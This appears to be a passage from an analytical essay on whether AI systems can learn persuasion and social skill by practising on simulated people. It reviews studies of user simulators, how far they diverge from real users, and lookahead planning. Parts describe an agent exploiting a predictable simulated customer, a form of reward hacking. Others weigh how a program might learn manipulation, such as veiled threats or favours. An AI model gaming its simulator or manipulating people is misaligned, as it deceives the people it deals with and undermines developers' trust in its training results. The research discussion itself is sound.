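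*LOGIGEN* (2026), which describes a method for generating customer-service tasks, reports an experiment in which an agent seems to have exploited a simulated person. The agent learned to handle requests from customers played by the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. The developers set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words, very low, so the customers were highly predictable. The agent's training scores rose quickly. When a different model, GPT-4.1, played the customers in retail tasks, the agent's performance improved for the first 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, whereas it never fell with DeepSeek-V3.2.

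*LOGIGEN* attributes this to the agent finding phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from one particular model. That explanation fits the curves, but the developers inferred it from the scores and did not isolate the phrasings. Simulated people may be especially easy to exploit if they are too agreeable. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that a simulated user that agrees with an assistant's mistakes can teach it to seek approval instead of completing the task.

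One way engineers limit the harm from simulator errors is to keep imagined runs short. With an error of 0.01 per turn, choosing the policy that does best in simulation can lose up to 0.4 over 20 turns but only 0.06 over three. A program can start from the middle of a recorded conversation, imagine three turns, and use a separate estimate of how promising the resulting situation is. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes a related method, in which a program plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, observes the result and plans again. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based simulators, mentions a system for computer tasks whose imagined plans help for up to three steps and get worse beyond that. Short runs are less suited to teaching social skill because patient manipulation takes a long time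 to work. A favour that wins an official's trust next year looks like wasted effort in a three-turn simulation, unless the separate estimate already reflects the value of that trust.

Another defence is to train several models on the same data and compare their predictions, which should agree where data is plentiful and will often differ where it is scarce. The developer can then train a policy that works in all the models, or subtract a penalty from its score wherever they disagree. In the calculation above, a penalty of four times the typical error would cut the best bizarre opening from 97 to 17 and the best ordinary one from 53 to 33. The program would then usually return to an ordinary opening, with a real success rate of 41%.

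Agreement among simulators is a sign of accuracy only if the models make different mistakes. Language models learn from much of the same text, and companies train most of them to be helpful, so they may be wrong in the same way. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested one customer-service agent with real people and with users played by three leading commercial models. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of the real people and with 82.4% to 84.4% of the simulated ones. The three simulated rates were within two points of one another but about 20 points too high, so the models' agreement would have been badly misleading as a sign of accuracy.

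Penalties for uncertainty also limit what a policy can learn. They discourage unfamiliar moves, good or bad, which keeps the policy close to what people in the records did. The policy can still discover new combinations of familiar moves, such as asking a question before choosing the message, but the penalties would rule out a form of manipulation that no human has tried.

### Training on many kinds of people at once

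A bolder defence, from robotics, is to make the simulator wrong in many different ways. In 2018 and 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block and then to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. The hand's policy was trained in a simulation that did not copy the hand accurately. The engineers used a technique called domain randomisation, varying friction, weights, sizes and other properties at random. The policy had to cope with thousands of slightly different worlds, and the real hand was, in effect, one more variation. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) explains that the wider the range of training conditions, the less likely it is that reality falls outside it. It applies the idea to AI agents that use software tools, with garbled text and temporary faults in place of friction and weight.

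The two-type example shows how this could work for people. Suppose nobody knows how often type B accepts statistics. The developer draws a new value between 0 and 1 for every simulated population instead of using the false value of 0.6. Giving everyone statistics then succeeds 50% of the time on average, and asking first succeeds 51.3% of the time. The learner correctly chooses to ask first, though the margin is narrow and nobody told it the true value. Asking first also never does worse than 51.3%, while giving everyone statistics can do as badly as 30%.

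The result depends on the range. If the developer were wrongly confident that the value lay between 0.4 and 0.8, statistics would succeed 54% of the time on average, and the learner would choose them. Too wide a range also causes trouble. If all four acceptance rates in the example could be anything from 0 to 1, either message would succeed half the time on average with either type. Asking first would succeed only 47.5% of the time, because it would drive away 5% of listeners and gain nothing. Random variation protects a learner from false confidence, but it can't replace knowledge of which message suits whom. Training with such variation favours policies that work on nearly everybody, like the robust designs that Bostrom suggested a more intelligent designer would choose.

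A policy with a memory can do better. The robot hand's policy could adjust to the particular simulated hand it was controlling. A persuader could likewise begin with harmless remarks, watch the reactions and adapt. Training on varied simulated people might teach something quite close to reading a person.

Deciding what to vary is the harder problem. Engineers know the laws of motion and are unsure of a few quantities in them, but developers have no comparable set of laws and quantities for people. A developer can vary a simulated manager's patience, suspicion or talkativeness, but those settings won't help if the simulator lacks a whole kind of reaction, such as pretending to agree and then warning colleagues.

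Research on varied simulated users has grown quickly since 2025. The simplest way to vary them is to randomize their wording. *LOGIGEN* did this by raising the temperature of its simulated customers. The agent then scored lower in training, but its performance with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually surpassed that of the agent trained on predictable customers.

A second approach gives each simulated user a random personality, such as an impatient one. In one study this helped, but less than training the simulator on messages from real people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, note that a language model told only to act as a user reacts in nearly the same way every time, while people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. They trained otherwise identical assistants on different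 simulated users and compared them on a benchmark made from real conversations. The assistant trained on users with random personalities beat the one trained on plain role-play 56.6% of the time, but lost 58.5% of the time to one whose simulated user had learned from real people's messages.

Other developers try to base the variation on real behaviour. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators*, a 2025 project that Phan and colleagues cite, added four kinds of difficult user. Phan and colleagues' own simulator has 13 patterns, which they derived from conversations in which people also reported what they were thinking. Some of its users hide the standard by which they judge an answer, keep changing their demands, or refuse to clarify what they want. Agents trained on this simulator did better than agents trained on users played by GPT-5.5 in tests with nine simulated users that neither group had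 encountered. The comparison can't separate the benefit of variety from that of realism, and all nine test users were language models. Phan and colleagues also point to earlier evidence that models exaggerate when developers simply instruct them to be difficult, so randomised users may turn out to be caricatures.

### Who can tell which errors matter?

A defender of the objection can accept all of this and still have a good reply. A simulator may need to be right only where its errors would change the choice, but somebody has to know the true reactions to find out where that is. The false simulator alone doesn't show that type B's 0.6 is the number to check.

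The method that Dann and colleagues propose illustrates the point. They set up a contest in which one player looks for the policy whose simulated value differs most from its real value, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference:

min over simulators *M̂* of max over policies *π* of |V_π(*M*) − V_π(*M̂*)|

Here V_π is the value of a policy, *M̂* is the simulator and *M* is the real world. In a simple two-dimensional control problem, their method cut prediction errors in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in simulation then performed nearly as well as possible in the true environment. But the formula includes *M*, so a developer can use the contest to find which reactions to check, but somebody still has to observe those reactions in the real world.

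Some errors become apparent soon after a policy is used with real people. If a seller expects statistics to persuade 54% of listeners but they persuade only 34%, the first 50 conversations should produce about 17 agreements instead of 27. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance, so 50 conversations are enough to expose the error.

Errors in the other direction can stay hidden. Suppose the simulator wrongly predicts that the opening question drives away half of all listeners instead of 5%. Asking first then succeeds only 27% of the time in the simulator, so the learner chooses statistics. The simulator predicts a 34% success rate for that choice, and the seller's records match the prediction month after month. Asking first would have succeeded 17 percentage points more often, but the seller has no reason to suspect this.

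Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, analyse this trap for a retailer who orders stock with the help of a simulator. If a shop sells everything it ordered, the retailer can't tell whether a larger order would have sold too. The researchers prove that data from the current policy can't reveal a change that affects only actions the policy never takes, unless the data determine the missing results in some other way. To detect such a change, the retailer has to try another action, and this costs money if the current policy was right all along. The researchers suggest limiting the cost by experimenting on a sample of shops for a fixed period.

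Many tests of simulated people have the same problem, because they compare one simulator with another. In their survey, Li and colleagues criticise research on simulated users for measuring realism against other role-playing models or the judgments of AI judges. An apparent improvement may then mean only that the simulator has become more like the models used to test it.

The reply is right that checking a simulator takes outside evidence, but this supports the evidential version of the objection, not the claim of circularity, since counting signatures requires no skill at persuasion. Checking a finished policy can also take far fewer conversations than learning from real people, as the 50 conversations show. Finding good moves that the simulator underrates takes more, because each move needs its own trial. Testing 10,000 neglected moves, with 50 conversations for each, would take 500,000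 conversations. A company with a popular chatbot could collect that many quickly, but a system with no access to people couldn't hold even the first 50.

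## Do pretrained language models already simulate people well enough?

Building and checking a simulator of people both require evidence about people. The main reply to the circularity objection is that human writing already contains much of this evidence. Language models absorb it during pretraining, the first stage of training, when they learn to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. Nobody has to set out to build a simulator, because a model can't predict a written conversation well without predicting how people reply.

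Suppose the text includes an email in which a supplier asks a purchasing manager to decide by Friday, followed by her reply. A model that assigns a high probability to her reply has learned something about how managers react to deadlines. The earlier emails are the situation *s*, the supplier's request is the action *a*, and the model's probabilities for what follows estimate P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), which a simulator has to provide. To run the simulator, a program repeatedly adds a remark to the text and has the model continue with the manager's reply.

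### How could text teach a model about minds?

One reason for doubt is that text doesn't include the beliefs and desires that led people to write it. Andreas (2022) explains in *Language Models as Agent Models* how a model might still infer some of them. In his account, a person's beliefs and desires lead to an intention, which produces the words. One author in one state of mind usually writes the whole document, so if the model can infer that state from the opening, it can predict the rest more easily.

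Andreas illustrates this with a made-up encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on the articles without author labels. Halfway through a new article, he could identify the author's type from the network's internal state 98% of the time. When he set that state to its average for the first type of author, the network produced that type's statements 89% of the time. It had learned to represent authors because doing so helped it predict text.

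Something similar happens with real writing. In a 2017 experiment that Andreas reviews, researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit came to track whether the reviewer was pleased. It predicted whether the star rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy, although the network had never seen any ratings. Andreas warns that such experiments show only narrow aspects of belief and intention, not a general model of the mind. His examples go no further than GPT-3.

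*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) compared 48 open models' accuracy on theory-of-mind questions with their accuracy on questions about what speakers imply without saying it. The two were correlated (*r* = 0.68), and theory-of-mind scores predicted accuracy on implied meaning better than tests of general language ability did. These results would make sense if models used the same representation of other people's minds for both kinds of question. The researchers call their evidence suggestive, and the correlation could also come from another general ability that the language tests don't measure.

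*Simulators* (janus, 2022) argues more generally that a network trained only to predict can produce characters with any goals, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of the network's own power. It compares the network to a law of physics, which governs how objects move but has no goal, and the characters in its text to those objects. The same network can write lines for a manager who takes bribes and for another who reports them. If janus is right, a simulator of people can be created without anyone wanting or having the skill of persuading people.

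If this reply is right, a program can learn social skill without making outside trials itself, though it still relies on trials that other people made. Every request, apology and sales pitch in the training text was one of these trials. The evidential version of the objection is therefore correct that facts about people have to come from contact with people, but it doesn't follow that the learner has to make that contact.

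### Does predicting what people say predict what will happen?

Rich Sutton, who argues that the world is too big for any simulator, also denies that language models are simulators. In the interview *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel suggests that a language model could hardly imitate all the text on the internet without building a model of the world. Sutton answers that imitating people who have a model of the world is different from having one. He says language models can predict what a person would say but "don't have the ability to predict what will happen."

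In a conversation, predicting what someone will say is nearly the same as predicting what will happen. When a seller writes to a purchasing manager, what happens next is mostly her reply. The difference matters when people's actions don't match their words. A manager may write that the contract looks fine and then never sign it. If the correspondence stops there, a model trained on it learns from the friendly email but not from the decision.

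Patel also points out that anyone can ask a model how a user is likely to respond. Sutton agrees that the model would answer well, but says that its next word is what it should say, not a prediction of how the world will respond. That describes a chatbot, which writes only one side of a conversation. In pretraining, however, a model learns to predict both sides, and a user simulator writes the human's side.

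Sutton's other complaint is harder to answer. He says that a real prediction leaves room for surprise, and that language models don't change when something unexpected happens. Patel replies that they do adjust within a single piece of work, for instance when a model abandons a failing approach to a maths problem and starts again. A simulator might likewise adjust to a particular manager when given her emails. But the adjustment is lost when the next conversation starts. If the simulator wrongly predicts that managers give in to deadlines, ten thousand refusals won't correct it unless somebody retrains it on them. Its owner therefore has to keep collecting evidence and updating it, which is a drawback. But Sutton hasn't shown that the simulator fails to make real predictions, since anyone can check them against conversations that weren't in the training text.

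Patel asks why the success of language models in mathematics shouldn't extend to other fields. Sutton says that mathematics is more like planning, because it involves working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas the empirical world "has to be learned." A supporter of practice in simulation can agree. AlphaZero worked out what followed from rules it already had, and a program that practises on simulated people would do the same with what the simulator had learned from text. Sutton and the supporter disagree about how much the simulator can learn from that text.

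### Can records of what people tried show what would work?

A language model learns by reading what others did and what came of it. It never gets to choose an action and see the result. This can mislead, as in the example of the hospital's reminder letters, because people have reasons for doing what they do. Suppose sellers offer discounts mainly to managers who seem hesitant. The records of 1,000 sales talks might look like this:

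| | Signed with a discount | Signed without a discount |
|---|---|---|
| 500 keen managers | 45 of 50 (90%) | 360 of 450 (80%) |
| 500 hesitant managers | 160 of 400 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| All managers | 205 of 450 (46%) | 380 of 550 (69%) |

The discount helps with both kinds of manager. But someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that discounts put managers off.

Whether a language model makes this mistake depends on whether the text contains the cues the sellers responded to. If the sellers noticed the hesitation in the managers' emails, the model can detect it there too and make a separate prediction for hesitant managers. If the sellers heard it over the telephone, the text doesn't show why some managers got a discount, and the model will learn the misleading pattern. The mistake is therefore less likely when dealings take place entirely in writing, because the person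 choosing the next message often had little more information than the model has.

Even then, somebody must have tried the move in a similar situation and left a record of it. When nobody has, the model has to base the reaction on whatever text seems closest, which may be the wrong kind. Andreas's network used the opening of an article as evidence about its author, and a model may likewise treat an unusual remark as evidence about the kind of document it is continuing. Veiled threats in a sales negotiation are probably more common in thrillers than in published business correspondence, so a simulated manager who receives one may react like a character in a thriller. People seldom publish the moves that a manipulator would most want to rehearse.

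Lampinen and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic about passive learning. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, they argue that a system can learn how to find out what causes what by watching others do it, especially when the examples come with explanations, and then use this strategy once it can act. Applied to persuasion, a model might learn from reading that good sellers ask a question, watch the response and then choose their approach. o3 mostly failed to do this in MindGames when its listener's preferences were hidden. But the model would still need somebody to try the strategy on, because the strategy alone doesn't let the model predict how real managers will take a move that nobody has made. Lampinen and colleagues also say that active learning can be substantially more effective, and they leave open how well their results would hold in less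 simplified settings.

### Simulating worlds made of text

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of a simulator pretraining supplies and how much a developer has to add. It studied environments simpler than people, which a program can explore by typing commands, including a household, a science laboratory, a text adventure and a shopping website called WebShop. The model read everything that had happened so far and the latest command, then predicted the text that would come back and whether the task was now complete. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

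| | Household | Laboratory | Text adventure | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, instructions only | 35% | 13% | 9% | 46% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67% | 49% | 44% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructions only | 65% | 57% | 18% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77% | 73% | 49% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% |

Three examples helped a great deal in the first three environments, so the general models already had much of what they needed. The low scores for the text adventure are partly an artefact, because there are many correct ways to describe the same room. But the small Qwen model beat all the general models after training on 40,000 recorded attempts, or 70,000 for WebShop. Training on records of a particular world therefore improved accuracy in that world more than general ability did.

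A better test of a simulator is whether plans made in it work outside it. The researchers had AI agents complete tasks in the Qwen simulator, then replayed the same commands in the real environment. On average, the replayed plans succeeded 96% as often as agents working in the real household, 91% as often in the laboratory and 92% as often in the text adventure. For WebShop, the figure was only 67%. The site has a huge range of products, and the simulator couldn't predict what a search would return. When the researchers gave the simulator real search results to start from, GPT-4o's figure rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

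People are surely more like WebShop than like a household with a few drawers. A seller could apply the same remedy by starting a simulated conversation from the manager's actual emails instead of an invented opening. It also matters who produced the records. Li and colleagues had collected theirs from GPT-4o, and in the laboratory, a simulator trained only on these records worked badly for a weaker agent, GPT-4o-mini, whose replayed plans succeeded half as often as its direct attempts. When the records came from four different agents, with no increase in their number, the replayed plans succeeded 81% as often. A simulator of customers trained on the conversations of polite, competent sales staff might likewise work badly for a program that behaves differently.

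Imperfect simulators were still useful. On WebShop, buying a product ends the task, so a mistake can't be undone. Checking the purchase in the simulator first improved the success rate of every agent tested, although GPT-5 gained only a few percentage points.

### How do simulated customers differ from real ones?

For people, the closest equivalent is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which used 165 customer-service tasks from a standard test, such as changing a flight or returning an air purifier. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customers, then had 31 language models play the same customers, talking to the same AI agent. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and included four small models fine-tuned to behave like humans.

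The researchers combined six comparisons into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. Four cover the customers' behaviour: their style, how they give information, how they ask for clarification, and how they react when things go wrong. The others cover how customers rate the agent and how often it succeeds with them. For each feature of behaviour, the score is

100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

where *M* is how often the feature appears in the model's messages and *H* how often it appears in people's. GPT-4o, for instance, used a polite expression in 49.0% of its messages and people did so in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48.

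Separate groups of real people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and GPT-5.1 73.5. More capable models did better within OpenAI's GPT family, but not reliably in other families. The four fine-tuned simulators scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

When asked for a name and postcode, one person in the transcripts typed only the name and the number. Playing the same customer, GPT-4o wrote a full sentence beginning "Sure!" and added that it unfortunately couldn't remember the order number. The person took eight turns to return the purifier, and GPT-4o took three. Of people's messages, 29% had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People who got the wrong answer tended to repeat themselves bluntly, while simulators more often suggested trying something else.

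These differences made the agent's work easier. It completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Phan and colleagues also report 63.6% with real people, so the two studies probably share their human conversations and shouldn't count as independent evidence. The agent did worse with the four fine-tuned simulators than with people, but Zhou and colleagues think this is because those models followed their instructions badly, not because they were realistic. For example, one of them sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

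Simulated customers also gave the agent better reviews than real customers did. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale's length. A company that relied on simulated customers' opinions would learn little about how much real customers disliked its product.

The real people in this experiment were also playing roles. They were American crowd workers following instructions about what to want, and none of them had bought a purifier. Someone who stands to lose money may well be less cooperative, in which case the gap is larger than the index indicates.

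One measure aims directly at the habit of telling too much. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) proposes to list the important pieces of information in a conversation, find the share *u* that came from the user, and compare the odds for simulated and real users:

*ρ* = [*u*_sim / (1 − *u*_sim)] / [*u*_real / (1 − *u*_real)]

If real customers supply 40% of the information and simulated ones 60%, *ρ* is 2.25. When *ρ* is 1, the agent has to find out as large a share of the information as it would with real customers. This matters a lot for persuasion, because a program that practised on managers who announce their budgets would not need to learn how to discover one.

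### Does a simulator capture the whole range of people?

A simulator that always produced the same customer would be a poor simulator, even if that customer were believable. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) therefore compared whole populations of real and simulated users. They took 5,000 real conversations in which people asked an AI system for help with code, and 5,000 in which people asked for help with writing. For each conversation, a model identified what the user wanted, and 24 simulators then each played a user with that goal. Another model described how each real and simulated user behaved, and a program sorted the descriptions into 500 types.

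The researchers measured the gap with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when each type is as common in one population as in the other. Two different groups of real users had a divergence of 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. Even the best simulators had much higher divergences. For coding, the best was Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.246, with GPT-5.4 just behind. For writing, the best was UserLM-8b, a fine-tuned simulator, at 0.411, although it had an advantage because its training data overlapped with the test. For every simulator, a simple statistical classifier could tell descriptions of real users from those of simulated ones at least 90% of the time.

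Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced some difficult behaviour in the coding conversations, such as rejecting a solution and asking for another. It did not reproduce users who were curt and gave orders, and it produced too many enthusiastic ones who said hello, thank you and goodbye. Most simulators also resembled one another much more than they resembled people. Combining two that differed helped a little. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation lowered the coding figure to 0.226.

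Mehri and colleagues conclude that larger models alone won't close the gap, and note that Meta's Llama 8B did better than its 70B version. But there is more room for optimism than that example implies, because in five of the six model families they tested in several sizes, the largest model came closest to real users on both coding and writing. The gap is still large, though models stronger than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro already exist and may have reduced it. No comparable test of them seems to have been published yet.

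Fidelity also depends on the task. One of the fine-tuned simulators, humanlm-opinion, nearly tied with the best commercial models at imitating people who want help with code, but it scored only 46.9 in Zhou and colleagues' customer-service test, far below all of those models. A good result for one kind of conversation is therefore weak evidence about another. Neither test included anyone trying to persuade the user of something. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) cites earlier research that also found mismatches with human behaviour in opinion surveys, moral decisions and economic choices.

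### Why are simulated people so easy to deal with?

Lin and Tomlin (2025) best explain these faults in *User Simulators Bridge RL with Real-World Interaction*, drawing on their own attempts to build simulated users. One cause is that the models have too much knowledge. A model playing a beginner in linear algebra understands any explanation at once, sometimes corrects the teacher, and will go on to prove a graduate-level theorem. It also remembers everything said, which no human student does. A tutor trained on such a student would never learn to explain anything well.

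Another cause is compliance. After pretraining, developers usually train a model further with human ratings to be a helpful assistant, and it stays helpful when it plays somebody else. Lin and Tomlin describe a simulated patient who volunteers every symptom in order, whereas part of a doctor's skill is drawing out what real patients hide or forget. The simulated patient's instructions make this worse because they have to contain all the symptoms from the start.

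They call a third fault "shallow acting". A model told to buy a good first espresso machine accepts the first reasonable offer, like somebody shopping for a friend. A person who has to live with the machine imagines scrubbing it every week, or arguing with the manufacturer about a spare part, and then compares it with a second and third machine. Telling the simulator to be persistent makes it stubborn without giving it reasons. The real purchasing manager has reasons, such as a colleague who lost his job over a bad contract, and much of persuading her is addressing them.

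The simulated student is only weak evidence against janus's claim that a clever predictor can portray somebody much less clever. Janus was writing about what a pretrained model can do in principle when the text before it makes a certain character likely, whereas most of the simulators in these tests were finished assistants acting on a short instruction. The tests therefore mainly show the limits of role-played simulators and are less informative about pretraining itself. One small experiment suggests that the later training is partly responsible for these limits. Mehri and colleagues found that, on writing tasks, a version of Qwen3.5-4B that had only been through pretraining was closer to real users than the finished assistant, though they describe this result as preliminary.

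### Attempts at repair

The easiest fix to try is a better instruction. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back, and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, but it also showed less emotion and expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. Its score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Correcting one habit can evidently make others worse, though the test covered only 50 tasks and one wording of the instruction, so a better one may exist.

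*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) restricts simulated pupils' working memory, instead of relying on instructions, to try to match the spread of real pupils' scores on a reading test. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) trains one model to write descriptions of individual users, which another model uses to play them.

Retraining the simulator goes further. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents Ditto, a small model by current standards, with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). During training, Ditto tries to play a person, and a judge, usually OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, scores the attempt and writes a critique. Ditto then tries again using the critique. Training reinforces the attempts that score well, so Ditto gradually comes to behave as if it had read a critique even when there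 is none.

Sun and colleagues tested Ditto on ten tasks, including false-belief questions, playing characters from novels, negotiating, and writing a user's messages to a chatbot. Its average score was 0.726, compared with 0.533 before training and 0.663 for GPT-5.4, which it beat on six of the ten tasks. The same model trained on the scores alone, without the critiques, reached 0.678, about three-quarters of the full improvement, so practice on the right tasks seems to have mattered more than the form of the feedback.

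It's less clear that Ditto is more like a person. No real people took part in the tests, and language models judged several of the tasks. A simulator trained to score well with such a judge may only be learning to produce what the judge rates as human. This risk is smaller when the judge can compare the simulation with a real conversation. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, the researchers themselves chose which of two simulations was closer to the original user. GPT-5.4 mini agreed with them 80.5% of the time when it had scored the two almost equally, and 97.4% of the time when its scores were far apart.

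An experiment at Stanford suggests that real conversations are hard to replace. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe spending a month trying to train a simulator of Reddit users on comments written by language models. They used the same method to train one model on 10,000 of these comments and another on about 10,000 real ones. The reward, which measured how similar the model's comment was to the one in the data, rose steadily with the synthetic comments but hardly moved with the real ones.

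To find out why, they measured how predictable each kind of comment was to Qwen3-8B, which hadn't been trained on either set. GPT-4o-mini's comments were about as predictable to it as its own. Real comments were much less predictable and far more varied. Under a post asking whether politics and social media were ruining people's lives, the models agreed or disagreed for a narrow set of reasons. Real users also mocked the question, or wrote that ignoring politics is a privilege many people don't have. A model trained on artificial comments was learning to sound like other language models. Wu and Khatua switched to collecting human data.

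The flat line for real comments may overstate the difficulty. People answer the same post in many different ways, so even a perfect simulator would rarely match the one comment used to compute its reward. The contrast still shows that progress on artificial data can be misleading. It also fits the information-theoretic limit on learning from a simulator, since comments written by a model can't add facts about people that the model never had.

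Lin and Tomlin conclude that a developer may need only "partial models", which reproduce the behaviour that matters for one task, rather than a complete simulated human. Grimm and colleagues express the same idea mathematically in their principle of value equivalence. A simulated purchasing manager has to hide her budget, worry about being blamed, and remember that the seller's last delivery was late. She doesn't have to be curt or avoid dashes, although a simulator that differs from people in ways like these scores lower on Zhou and colleagues' index.

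By this standard, the general scores could understate or overstate how good a simulator is. Much of the gap they record is in manners, which might not affect whether a sale succeeds. But none of these studies measured how often simulated people give in to flattery, deadlines or threats compared with real ones, so a simulator could score above 90 on every index here and still be wrong about all three.

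## Does planning in imagination improve social performance?

An AI system with even an imperfect simulator of people can try several remarks on an imagined partner just before it speaks and choose the best, much as AlphaZero's search tries out moves. Researchers call this lookahead. The system can also improve its policy in advance by practising on whole imagined conversations.

### How SOTOPIA measures social skill

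Many of these experiments use SOTOPIA, a test environment in which two characters hold a conversation. Each character has a personality, a background, a secret and a private goal. In an example from Jiang, Shi and colleagues' *One Model, All Roles* (2026), Sophia wants to sell her apples for $2.00 a pound and Mia wants to pay $1.50. According to *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026), SOTOPIA has 450 tasks. Its creators selected 70 tasks with more complicated goal conflicts to form SOTOPIA-Hard. A conversation ends when one character leaves or after 20 turns.

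In the experiments described here, language models play both characters, and another model, the judge, reads the conversation and scores each character on seven criteria. The main one is how far the character achieved its goal, scored from 0 to 10. The others are believability, knowledge gained, the effect on the relationship, financial benefit, keeping secrets and following social rules.

### Looking one reply ahead

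*Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a simple form of lookahead called Foresee and Act. The agent drafts a remark, a model predicts the situation that would follow, including how the partner might interpret the remark, and the agent revises its draft based on the prediction. In 100 SOTOPIA-Hard conversations with GPT-4o as the partner, most combinations of agent and predictor achieved higher goal scores than the agent alone, by up to 18%, though some stayed about the same or did worse.

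The best agents were not always the best predictors. Acting alone, GPT-4.1 scored 6.04 and Llama 4 only 4.52. When the models supplied predictions instead, the scores were almost equal, at 6.34 with GPT-4.1 and 6.36 with Llama 4. This counts against the third premise of the circularity objection, because Llama 4 seems to have predicted reactions as usefully as GPT-4.1 despite being less able to act on them. But part of the benefit may have come from giving the agent a second chance at its remark, which would help regardless of which model made the prediction.

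In a written test of false beliefs, Zhou, Liu and colleagues also separated knowledge from its use. OpenAI's o1 answered 83.5% of the questions correctly on its own and 94.3% with notes on who had seen and done what. The notes came from o3-mini, which was slightly worse than o1 at answering the questions itself.

### How SocialDreamer plans a remark

Foresee and Act considers only one possible future, although a partner's thoughts are hidden and several replies may be plausible. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialDreamer*, present a system that keeps track of several possibilities. On each turn, it goes through four steps:

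1. It lists hypotheses about the situation, including what the partner knows, believes and wants, and gives each a probability.
2. It drafts one or more remarks. For each remark and hypothesis, it predicts how the partner would take the remark, what they might reply and what situation would result. The predicted reply may depend only on information the partner has.
3. It scores each predicted outcome by how much it would help with the goal, averages the scores according to their probabilities, and uses the results to choose or revise its remark.
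4. After the partner replies, it compares the reply with its predictions and gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted it best.

In simplified form, the value of a remark *a* is

V(*a*) = Σ P(*h*) × P(*k* | *h*, *a*) × *v*(*k*)

where the sum covers every hypothesis *h* and predicted outcome *k*, and *v*(*k*) is the outcome's score. After the actual reply *y*, the new probability of each hypothesis is proportional to

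P(*h*) × Σ P(*r* | *h*, *a*) × M(*y*, *r*)

where the sum covers the predicted replies *r*, and M(*y*, *r*) measures how closely the actual reply matches each of them.

Suppose a sales program estimates a 60% chance that a purchasing manager is short of money and a 40% chance that she fears being blamed for a bad purchase. It predicts that a discount would get a favourable reply 70% of the time if she is short of money and 20% if she fears blame. For a reference from another customer, the figures are 20% and 80%. The discount has the better overall chance, 50% against 44%, so the program offers it.

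The manager replies coolly, which was more likely if she fears blame, so the probability of that hypothesis rises from 40% to 64% (0.4 × 0.8 divided by 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3). The reference now has a 58% chance of success and another discount only 38%, so the program changes its approach. However, this calculation can only shift probability between the explanations included in the program. If the manager is collecting quotes to use against her present supplier, and no hypothesis covers this, the program will misread her.

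### What the lookahead gained

Sun, Chang and colleagues tested SocialDreamer on 90 SOTOPIA-Hard conversations, after leaving out ten about hurting others or selling things the seller didn't own. SocialDreamer and the two methods they compared it with all ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. GPT-6.1 Terra played the partner, and GPT-6.2 Sol was the judge.

| | Direct answers | Foresee and Act | SocialDreamer |
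|---|---|---|---|
| Goal achieved (0 to 10) | 3.44 | 3.58 | 4.49 |
| Believability (0 to 10) | 8.49 | 7.86 | 7.72 |
| Knowledge gained (0 to 10) | 5.24 | 5.40 | 5.78 |
| Relationship (−5 to 5) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Financial benefit (−5 to 5) | 0.38 | 0.28 | −0.26 |

SocialDreamer's goal score was 30.5% higher than the score for direct answers. Without the fourth step, in which it reweights its hypotheses, the score fell to 4.21. When the researchers also had it predict the resulting situation directly, without first predicting the partner's replies, the score fell to 3.93. Reweighting hypotheses and predicting replies therefore each contributed about a quarter of the gain, and the rest came from listing hypotheses and comparing outcomes.

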